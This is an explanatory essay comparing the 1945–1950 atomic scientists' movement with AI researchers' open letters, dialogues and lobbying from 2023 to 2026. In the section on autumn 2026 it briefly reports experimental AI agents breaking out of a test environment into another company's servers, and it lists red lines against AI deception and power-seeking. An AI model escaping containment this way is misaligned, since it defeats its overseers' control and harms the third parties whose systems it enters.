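# The atomic scientists' campaign of 1945–1950 and scientists' warnings about AI: what the comparison shows

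## What did the atomic scientists do from 1945 to 1950?

The atomic scientists' movement was a political campaign by scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and their allies. At its height, from late 1945 to 1947, its members wanted civilians to run atomic energy in the United States and an international authority to control it worldwide. Since 2023 many leading researchers in artificial intelligence have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and some of them have called for an international agency to govern it. The two campaigns are worth comparing because in both, people with inside knowledge of a technology warned governments and the public that it could destroy civilisation, and because historians know how the first one ended. In a 2023 article in The Atlantic, *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*,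 the political scientist John Mark Hansen presented the Chicago bomb scientists as a model for AI developers.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence is AI that would surpass people in nearly all intellectual work; as far as anyone knows, it does not exist. International control means placing a dangerous technology under a body with authority over states. In 1946 its advocates wanted this body to own or manage atomic plants and materials, not just inspect them. But the American *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed that it take over only the dangerous activities and leave other research in national and private hands.

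### Warnings from inside the project

In the summer of 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had seen the work at the Los Alamos laboratory, told both Roosevelt and Churchill that only a universal agreement could prevent a nuclear arms race. According to *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024), Roosevelt showed some interest in talking to Stalin about the bomb, but Churchill vetoed the idea and told his science adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined". Bohr's appeal failed, but his worry about an arms race spread among the physicists on the project.

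On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb under Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), Arthur Compton reported this to the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, which he directed, and scientists there formed a committee under James Franck to study the question. Franck was a refugee from Germany who had served in its poison gas programme in the First World War and had come to regret it. His seven-member committee, which included the physicist Leo Szilard, finished its report by 11 June. Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the text.

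In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) disclaimed any authority on national policy and presented themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware. They then considered how the United States might stay safe without an agreement. They argued that secrecy would work for a few years at most, because the basic physics was common knowledge and Soviet scientists could retrace the American steps. Trying to corner the uranium supply would also fail, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land surface and would surely find some of its own. American industry could produce more and bigger bombs, but an attacker could plant bombs in American cities beforehand and set them off together, so a larger stockpile would not remove the temptation to strike first. They expected other nations to need three or four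 years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. By then, they calculated, ten tons of atomic explosives might be enough to destroy the industry and most of the population in an area of 500 square miles.

The Franck Report argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan under two different assumptions. If an international agreement was possible, a surprise attack on a Japanese city would destroy the trust it needed, so the United States ought to show the weapon first to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. If agreement was out of reach, the first explosion would start an arms race, so the United States had every reason to put off even a demonstration in order to lengthen its lead. The second argument was shrewd because it gave readers who had no faith in treaties a reason for restraint, but it was also advice on how to run an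 arms race.

They offered only preliminary suggestions for how international control would work. An international board could ration uranium ore, which would be simple but would rule out nuclear power. Or it could permit unlimited production and track every pound of uranium mined, which would allow power stations but require more trust. Either agreement would need real controls, and each state would have to treat obstruction of the inspectors as a denunciation of the treaty. The only effective alternative to international control they knew of was to disperse America's big cities and essential industries across the country.

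Military censors inked out parts of the report in every copy. Where the report called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, the censor changed "million" to "thousand". The report still reached the Interim Committee. Stimson asked four senior scientists, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Compton, whether any demonstration could be as effective as an attack on cities in making Japan surrender. They replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Von Hippel points out that the question left out what Franck's group cared about most, which was what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack.

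Szilard next tried a petition. In an early version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, he asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people at Chicago signed it. He also sent the text to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In his cover letter of July 4, 1945, he reminded them that people everywhere blamed the Germans for keeping silent about Nazi crimes, and said the bomb scientists would have less excuse for silence. He then softened the demand to broaden support. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked that the country not use the bomb unless it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Seventy people at Chicago signed this version, including the physicist Eugene Wigner and many junior chemists and research assistants.

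Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*. Someone on the project studied it afterwards. Two undated lists in the same archive file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates on which many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, thinks officials drew up the lists to retaliate. That is plausible, but the lists alone do not prove it.

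### From laboratory associations to a federation

Attempts to influence policy from the inside had now failed three times. In *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, Drueding (2004) argues that this disappointment and the public silence of the project's eminent men pushed ordinary laboratory scientists into politics. Her study relies heavily on Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), the standard history of the movement. She values the book's detail but thinks it treats everyone in it too kindly.

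After Hiroshima, scientists formed associations at most of the major laboratories: the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, the Association of Oak Ridge Scientists, the Association of Los Alamos Scientists and others. The Army had unintentionally made this easy by gathering researchers at a few sites. *Introduction of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Garisto, 2021) notes that this had connected them as never before, and that some of them had experience of political organising from the labour activism of the 1930s. The associations kept quiet in public for about two months at the War Department's request. In October they spoke out over a bill in Congress, and by the end of that month people from every major project laboratory had come to Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists. It soon merged with a partner organisation open to all scientists and engineers and became the Federation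 of American Scientists.

According to a wire report from November 1945, Manawatu Times' *Atomic Scientists Form Federation*, the Federation's founders made up more than 90 per cent of the 1,300 scientific workers who had produced the bomb. That figure probably came from the Federation itself, but Briggle also reports, in the encyclopedia article *Federation of American Scientists*, that roughly nine in ten project scientists supported its aims. The movement was small relative to the whole profession. Briggle counts about 3,000 people in it, a minority of American scientists, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* gives nearly 2,500 members by 1948.

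The campaigners were mostly young, and only six of the 23 delegates at the Washington office in November 1945 were 35 or older. Some famous scientists joined them, including Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, the physicist Edward Condon and, from 1946, Albert Einstein. But Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Fermi, Compton and James Conant, who already had influence as government advisers, stayed outside the movement, and most of them opposed it in its first fight.

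### The fight over the May–Johnson bill

The War Department had prepared its own bill on who should run atomic energy after the war. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, two lawyers working for the department drafted it with the Interim Committee. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill on 3 October 1945, and Truman sent Congress a message of support the same day.

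The bill would have set up a part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy administrator to do the daily work. It would have allowed military officers to hold these two posts. The commission would have had custody of all ores, plants, technical information and patents in the field, authority over all research involving fission, on any scale, and the power to suppress at the source any information it wanted kept secret. Drueding gives the penalties as up to ten years in prison and $100,000 for breaking a security rule, and up to thirty years and $300,000 for passing on information with intent to harm the country. Other accounts give lower figures.

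Drueding does not regard the bill as an open grab for power by the military, and its text seems to support her. But the scientists, judging from their wartime experience, assumed that a general would be administrator and an admiral his deputy, and that the part-time commissioners would leave everything to the two officers. They were even more alarmed that the bill made no provision for a future international agreement and had little on peaceful uses. Howard Curtis, a physicist at Oak Ridge, said that a scientist abroad would conclude from its tone that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way".

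May held a single day of hearings on the bill, on 9 October. The witnesses included General Leslie Groves, the Army's head of the Manhattan Project, and Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science administrator. At about the same time, Szilard brought copies of the bill to Chicago. The Atomic Scientists of Chicago met that evening, and within days every association was debating the text by telegram and telephone. On 11 October, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed the bill in a telegram meant for publication. It was supposed to quell the dissent, but many of the younger scientists took it as an insult. Herbert Anderson, a physicist who had been at the Chicago meeting, had already written to a colleague at Los Alamos that his confidence in these leaders was shaken and he believed they had been "duped".

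The scientists at Los Alamos hesitated longest to oppose the bill. Oppenheimer had let them talk freely with each other during the war, and many trusted him when he said that he and the other advisers were working to improve it. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge had worked under strict compartmentalisation, where each group knew only its own part of the work, and they wanted no more of it. Drueding's explanation is that the more secrecy people had endured, the more they opposed the bill. This fits the pattern, although loyalty to a popular director would explain the hesitation at Los Alamos nearly as well.

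By 15 October several scientists were working from the Wardman Park Hotel in Washington. They first demanded another day of hearings, and got it on 18 October. Szilard and Anderson testified against the bill. Compton, who had not signed the telegram, complained about the bill's security provisions. Oppenheimer supported the bill with an amendment. He had told a congressional committee that "you could do almost anything under that bill" and that a wise commission would therefore have a free hand. His critics agreed that the bill allowed almost anything, but they did not want to rely on the commission being wise.

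After the hearing, lobbying became routine. Scientists at the four main project sites agreed to send representatives to Washington and to meet senators three times a week. The Chicago group enlisted Edward Levi, a law professor. The League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, backed civilian control, and people all over the country sent Congress a flood of letters against the bill. Time's *The Guilty Men*, published in those weeks, reported that some of the scientists were talking of violating the Army's security regulations to force a showdown. The bill's supporters also organised, and two hundred people from the California Institute of Technology and neighbouring institutions, including Oppenheimer, wrote to the President and Congress in its favour, pointedly as "private citizens".

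The House committee toned down the bill's security provisions in late October, but the opposition continued. In November Truman began to withdraw his support, and by December resistance in the Senate was so strong that nobody brought the bill up for discussion. The historian Donald Strickland, whom Garisto quotes, called the episode "the first large confrontation of scientists and politicians in American history".

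It is harder to say how much of this was the scientists' doing. The War Department had sent its bill to Congress without clearing it with the Bureau of the Budget or other departments, and John Snyder, a senior official in Truman's administration, wrote an analysis of its defects. Brien McMahon, an ambitious young senator from Connecticut, wanted a special Senate committee on atomic energy and secured its chairmanship. The bill therefore had opponents whom the scientists didn't need to persuade. But without the scientists' protest, the hearings would have ended after one day of friendly testimony, and Snyder's objections, at least as the National WWII Museum reports them, were close to theirs.

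### What the Atomic Energy Act gave and what it cost

McMahon's committee opened its hearings on 27 November, with Condon as its adviser and scientists as its main witnesses. The scientists in effect taught the senators a course in physics, because they believed that lawmakers who understood the atom would legislate sensibly about it. Many in government thought this presumptuous and told the scientists they were not competent to discuss policy.

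McMahon's bill, introduced on 20 December, answered nearly every complaint about May–Johnson. It would create a full-time civilian commission, responsible to the President, with a monopoly on producing fissionable material. The commission would have to spread scientific information as well as guard it, and penalties would not exceed those in the Espionage Act. Any later international agreement would override the law. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that Groves objected to the weak security provisions, the small role for the military and civilian custody of the weapons. Secretary of the Navy James Forrestal wanted a formal link between the commission and the armed forces. Truman nevertheless endorsed a civilian commission in a public letter at the end of January 1946, and the bill seemed likely to pass.

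On 16 February, news broke that the Canadian police had arrested 22 people on charges of passing information, some of it about the bomb, to the Soviet Union. Letters in support of the bill dwindled almost immediately. Groves blamed "loose talk among irresponsible scientists" for leaks. On 12 March Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed an amendment to create a military board with the right to look into every matter before the commission. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington and won the sympathy of General Eisenhower, then Chief of Staff. He helped Vandenberg rewrite the amendment so that the board would deal only with military applications. None of the associations formally approved the compromise, and some members thought that Hogness could have won more if he had asked for it.

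The committee made deeper changes to the secrecy provisions. In April it renamed the section on "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information". Information about atomic energy, which McMahon's original text had left open unless the commission restricted it, would now be restricted until the commission released it. The Federation's leaders set aside their objections and pushed for quick passage. The Senate approved the bill by voice vote on 1 June. In the House, Representative J. Parnell Thomas tried to stall it with charges of subversion at Oak Ridge, but the House added 71 amendments and passed it on 20 July by 265 votes to 79. A joint committee removed the provisions for military membership of the commission but kept wide powers for the FBI and the death penalty for intentional leaks. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the five civilian commissioners took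 over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

The scientists won the civilian control they had asked for, but they did much worse on their demand for open science than accounts of their victory tend to suggest. The National WWII Museum credits them with relaxing the limits on sharing knowledge. But the heaviest penalty in the bill they had defeated was, by Drueding's figures, thirty years in prison, and the Act that replaced it allowed execution. Scientists and contractors who wanted access to restricted data now needed an FBI investigation. The Act also stopped the transfer of atomic technology to other countries, even allies such as Britain, which had been a partner in the wartime work. An encyclopedia article, *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, describes a "substantial rift" between the American and British governments. In the autumn of 1949 the Federation of American Scientists was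 still telling its members that any cooperative arrangement in this field would need Congress's approval.

The campaign, whose best-known slogan began with the words "no secret", thus ended in a law built around secrecy. Most of the damage came after the spy arrests, which the scientists could neither foresee nor answer. The rest came from their own choice in April to accept the secrecy provisions for the sake of the civilian commission, though that may well have been the best bargain available.

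### Teaching the public

Besides lobbying, the scientists worked to educate the public. Their full slogan was "No secret; no defense; world control", and they believed that anyone who understood the first two points would accept the third. In November 1945 the Federation joined with eleven civilian organisations to set up the National Committee on Atomic Information, which supplied speakers, discussion guides and newsletters to churches, unions and women's clubs. By June 1946 the committee had sold 30,000 copies of a leaflet called *Education for Survival*. Drueding, drawing in part on the historian Paul Boyer, describes a wide reach into the press and radio, with a hired publicist writing articles for prominent scientists to sign, and Oppenheimer, Urey and Franck speaking in the intervals of New York Philharmonic broadcasts.

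The Atomic Scientists of Chicago launched the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945, with Rabinowitch as editor. It mixed political news with analysis for scientists and lay readers, and had a circulation of about 16,000 by the end of its first year. The movement's book, *One World or None*, came out in March 1946 and sold nearly 100,000 copies at a dollar each. Katharine Way, who had signed Szilard's petition, conceived the book and edited it with Dexter Masters of the publisher McGraw-Hill. Einstein, Bohr, Oppenheimer, Wigner and an air force general contributed. Philip Morrison, one of the first Americans to see the ruins of Hiroshima, described an atomic explosion over New York because he thought pictures of a Japanese city would leave Americans unmoved. Other chapters explained how a chain reaction works, why no air defence could stop enough attackers, and how soon another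 industrial country could build a bomb.

The book gave no single plan of action. Its contributors wanted readers to study, talk to their friends and write to Congress. Elmer Davis, a well-known commentator who had run the government's wartime information office, found them convincing on physics but complained of their "terrifying unawareness of politics". Drueding treats his criticism as an attempt to shut scientists out of public debate. That seems hasty, because the contributors did disagree about what should be done. Szilard put his hopes in inspection backed by scientists who would report violations by their own governments, while Einstein wanted a supranational organisation with its own army.

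Money came mostly through the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Einstein chaired. Oregon State University's archive guide *Peace* credits Einstein and Szilard with founding it. Drueding traces the idea to the spring of 1946, when Daniel Melcher, the director of the National Committee, and Harold Oram, a professional fundraiser, visited Einstein. The first appeal went out by telegram in late May with Einstein's warning that the atom had "changed everything save our modes of thinking", and it brought in nearly $100,000. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) reported that in November the committee announced a campaign for $1,000,000 to inform the public of six statements. The first three, which could pass as technical, were that atomic bombs were cheap and would become more destructive, that there was no defence against them, and that other nations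 would learn to make them. The other three were that preparing for atomic war would erode the social order, that the next war would be atomic and would destroy civilisation, and that only international control and an end to war could prevent this. The committee presented all six as facts on which atomic scientists agreed.

The Emergency Committee's income did little for the lobbyists because the committee was tax-exempt, so it could pay for education but not for a group that campaigned for legislation. The Federation spent only about $23,000 in the first eight months of 1946 and was $10,000 in debt by September, a few weeks after its greatest success in Congress. Last-minute donations from members kept it going. Some of its leaders proposed making the Federation tax-exempt, but the member associations refused because it would have had to give up lobbying. Instead, they set up a separate educational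 body with $13,600 in starting funds from the Emergency Committee.

### The position by 1950

International control had been the scientists' main aim from the start, but they had no bill to defeat or vote to win on it. In November 1945 some of them began detailed studies of whether inspectors could detect bomb-making at each stage of production. The War Department took over this work in January, and a United Nations scientific committee later drew on it. Other scientists advised private study groups on treaty drafts. At Oak Ridge, four scientists wrote to 154 public figures, mostly American and British, about founding a world government and received more than a hundred replies, according to an Inkstick article based on archival records. When the State Department produced the Acheson–Lilienthal Report in March 1946, the movement promoted it around the country. After that, the decision was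 up to diplomats. By March 1947 the associations had nearly given up hope, and in the spring of 1948 the UN negotiations on the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, ended in deadlock.

The stalemate split the movement over what to ask for next. Some members wanted to press for full world government, while others wanted to be patient with the United Nations. Urey began to consider an alliance of states willing to give up part of their sovereignty for defence against totalitarianism, which was almost the reverse of the original idea. In April 1948 only eight of the Emergency Committee's twelve members would sign a statement calling for more education and continued faith in the UN. Oram reported that the committee still had at least 15,000 financial supporters, but he saw no honest way to raise money for a group that could not agree on its message. The committee stopped its appeals that June.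 The National Committee on Atomic Information, the educational body founded in 1946, lost its main source of funds as a result and closed. In 1949 the council of the Federation of American Scientists said that the United States and the Soviet Union were no closer to agreement on atomic energy than two and a half years earlier, and that further talks confined to atomic weapons offered little hope.

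Accounts differ on why the organisations shrank. Von Hippel emphasises that public interest faded and the scientists went back to research and teaching. Drueding, relying on Jessica Wang's work with FBI files, gives more weight to the anticommunist investigations, which made members so cautious that by 1949 some declined to comment on science policy as "outside their field of competence". The dates suggest that neither account is complete. The Federation was in debt by September 1946, and the Emergency Committee's members could no longer agree while it still had donors. Both problems arose well before the spy case of 1950 brought the closest surveillance. But fear of infiltration was already affecting the movement in July 1946, when the National Committee dismissed Melcher.

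In 1950 the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, a much weaker Federation and the *Bulletin* remained. The Emergency Committee had used its last fundraising drive, in the spring of 1948, to meet its commitments to the *Bulletin*, and had asked its supporters to back the magazine from then on. The committee dissolved in September 1951.

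## What have AI scientists done since 2023?

Within three months of Hiroshima, the bomb scientists had founded a federation and were meeting senators every week. AI researchers have relied mainly on open letters. Small non-profit organisations wrote most of these letters and collected the signatures. The researchers have not formed a membership organisation to campaign, as the bomb scientists did with the Federation of American Scientists.

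### A pause letter and a single sentence

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and Elon Musk. Published counts of the signatures range from about 30,000 to more than 50,000, but no leading laboratory stopped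 training.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, had not signed. He later explained that he did not want to criticise companies in public while he worked for one. On 1 May 2023 he announced that he had left Google and could now talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company.

Four weeks later he and Bengio were the first two signatories of the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. In one sentence, the signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed by the day of the release. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and professors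 from Chinese universities, but none of Meta's leaders.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* has no addressee and proposes no measures. In the preamble, the center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make the number of experts who shared that concern common knowledge. A longer text would have lost signatories, since each added demand gives people something else to disagree with. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that people needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb existed. That model is awkward, because Bohr and Franck had those conversations and failed to change what their governments did.

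The researchers began by demanding a specific limit, which the laboratories ignored, and then fell back on a sentence that almost any worried expert could sign. More than two years passed before another big public letter was as concrete as the first.

### Meetings with Chinese scientists

More specific proposals came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) lists the founders as Bengio, Russell, Zhang Ya-Qin and Andrew Yao. Zhang was the founding dean of AIR, an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Yao, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The first meeting was at Ditchley Park, an English country house, on 18–20 October 2023. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from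 the UN's telecommunications agency ITU, credits the meeting's statement to nineteen authors.

At the second meeting, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, the scientists agreed on "red lines" for AI. No system should be able or allowed to copy or improve itself without human approval, to seek power, to deceive its makers, or to help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported that they compared the task with the scientific and government contacts that helped to avert nuclear war. On the second day they took the proposal to senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by FAR.AI, a research organisation that helped to organise the dialogues, says that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". But organisers have good reason to report enthusiasm,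 and officials can easily express it for a text that does not bind them.

In Venice in September 2024 the scientists worked out how states might enforce the red lines. Under their statement, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own national authorities that a system will not cross them. States could then hold each other to common standards, for example by closing their markets to those who did not comply. The scientists met again in Shanghai in July 2025 and in London in April 2026. In London they warned that within a year, non-state groups with little technical skill might acquire some cyberattack capabilities that only states have had.

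It is hard to trace any government decision to these meetings. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, credit unofficial talks with helping to prepare an official US–China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but those were separate talks on AI in national security, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. In September 2026 the two countries began a new dialogue on AI around Xi Jinping's visit to the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #82*). By then both governments had other reasons to talk. MacCarthy and Schonander had argued for such a dialogue that May because of security concerns over Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. The scientists may have made agreement easier, but that would be difficult to prove.

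### Employees' letters and calls for a ban

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter about their right to speak. Six of them stayed anonymous, The Hill reported. The group wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies, and they asked the companies to drop all agreements that forbid criticism over risks.

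The big public letters resumed in autumn 2025. On 22 September, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Three organisations had prepared it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and an AI research centre at Berkeley that Russell founded. The signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines with strong enforcement. In early December 2026 there was no sign that governments would meet that deadline.

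A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. In March 2026 a still wider coalition endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which aims to keep humans in charge of AI. It included the teachers' and actors' unions, Christian groups, a conservative family institute and Progressive Democrats of America. This coalition resembles the mix of women's clubs, farmers and trade unions that supported civilian control in 1945.

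Employees of the AI companies published a more cautious appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026. One copy lists 1,171 signatories, Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 the day after publication, and Willison, a programmer, later reported 1,324. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems. Because competition kept each company and each country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

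The signatories asked for the means to slow down. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the statement contains no threshold or date. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote in a personal comment that he would like the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. Several others used nuclear comparisons. Leo Gao of OpenAI likened AI that builds better AI to a runaway chain reaction, and wrote that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally.

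Comparing *Pacing the Frontier* with the Statement on Superintelligence suggests that the strength of a demand depends on who has to sign it. People outside the companies could call for a prohibition, but *Pacing the Frontier* had to ask for less because it was meant for a thousand employees and several of their bosses to sign. It did have the authority of people who could see the work from the inside.

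### The autumn of 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of experimental OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, which makes tools for building AI applications. Other developers later reported similar incidents. The warnings that followed were more frequent and sharper in tone.

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the industry of not grasping the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). Days later Amodei published an essay asking his own industry to slow down. At the end of the month Hinton, Bengio and scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic published a paper arguing that automating AI research with AI could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of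 AI builds a more capable one. They urged governments to act (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

The most technical of the letters came out on 13 October, with 463 signatories from 34 countries, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, they want any model capable of cyberattacks to be cut off from outside networks by default at first. They also want an international body to write standards for connecting such models more safely, and a requirement that developers report every containment failure to that body, for eventual publication. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), he has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and provide little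 evidence about existential risk. That may be right, but it is no objection to this letter, because containment standards are a remedy for engineering failures.

It is uncertain how much of the profession the campaigners speak for. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That share is striking because their careers depend on the technology, but it is well below the nine in ten project scientists who reportedly supported the Federation's aims in 1945.

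Around the start of December, a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Its model was the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, a mass movement of citizens, rather than the scientists' campaign of 1945. Meanwhile, Amodei published a second essay with a five-part outline of what AI legislation should contain, according to Zvi's *AI #197*.

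### The methods compared

| Method | Atomic scientists, 1945–1950 | AI scientists, 2023–2026 | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | Szilard's petition, sent to the President through official channels; 70 signatures at Chicago | Public letters, with between 13 and more than 50,000 signatures | Truman did not see Szilard's petition before Hiroshima. The AI letters drew wide attention, but no leading laboratory stopped training after the 2023 letter. |
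| Lobbying on one bill | Opposed May–Johnson, then supported McMahon's bill | Supported SB 1047 in California | A federal Act in 1946, with civilian control and strict secrecy. A veto in 2024, then a weaker state law in 2025. |
| Own journal | *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, from December 1945 | Newsletters and blogs, but no shared journal | The *Bulletin* outlived the movement. AI researchers have no publication of similar standing. |
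| Mass education | *One World or None*, leaflets, radio talks | Interviews, books, support for protest groups | Many letters to Congress in 1945, then fading interest. Public concern about AI is wide, but the researchers' share in it is unclear. |
| Contact with scientists in the rival state | Almost none; Szilard published an open letter to Stalin in 1947 | Five International Dialogues on AI Safety | No result in the 1940s. Joint statements on AI, but no government commitment that can be traced to them. |
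| Resignation | Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 and kept his reasons private | Hinton in 2023, several OpenAI researchers in 2024, Coxon in 2026 | Rotblat's departure had no public effect at the time. The AI resignations made news, and those of 2024 changed a policy at OpenAI. |

AI scientists have most outdone the atomic scientists in reaching colleagues in a rival country. American physicists in the late 1940s had almost no way to meet Soviet colleagues, who could not speak freely. When four leading Soviet scientists publicly addressed Einstein in 1947, they attacked his support for world government. Chinese and Western AI scientists have met five times since 2023 and have signed joint statements on what AI systems must not do. Some of the Chinese scientists have good access to officials in Beijing, though they are hardly free to campaign against their government as Szilard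 did against his.

Resignation also means more now than it did at the end of the war, when most bomb scientists were leaving the laboratories anyway and leaving conveyed no protest. AI researchers who quit a leading company may give up a great deal of money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. After the press reported on these agreements that May, OpenAI released former employees from them. This is about the clearest case in which a few researchers, acting as individuals, changed what an AI company did, though the change concerned their freedom to warn and did not limit what the company could build.

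The AI researchers' weakest point compared with the atomic scientists is that they have no equivalent of the *Bulletin*. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence, which governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. It gives officials a shared set of facts, but it cannot campaign for a policy because it is written for thirty or so governments. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter and many blogs do argue for policies, but each has its own readers.

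People working on AI safety also disagree about whether to seek public support at all. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a community that long preferred to work from inside, through jobs in laboratories, government and think tanks. The writer Anton Leicht fears that a popular movement would push unworkable proposals and tie serious organisations to "crackpot" protesters. Cathy Rogers, who studies social movements, replies that specialists underrate the public's ability to follow a complex subject. The atomic scientists never faced this choice so sharply. They lobbied senators and sold leaflets in the same months, and letters from the public gave their visits to Congress some weight.

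### SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, is the best test of whether AI scientists can win a legislative fight. Its final version covered models that took more than $100 million and 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and pay for yearly outside audits from 2026. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules, and the bill would have legally protected employees who reported dangers.

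The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, which in California means helping to shape and promote it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell wrote in support, and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it.

As in 1945, though, eminent scientists were on both sides. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor known for her work on image recognition, argued that the bill would harm university research and developers who share their models openly. LeCun and the AI researcher Andrew Ng also opposed it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, publicly opposed it. In August Wiener amended the bill, dropping a planned state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before harm had occurred. Both chambers had passed it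 by the end of that month, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his veto message Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He wrote that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. The objection has some force, but the bill's supporters replied, reasonably, that new and dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in the largest models. Newsom also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which probably explains his position as much as the argument over size does.

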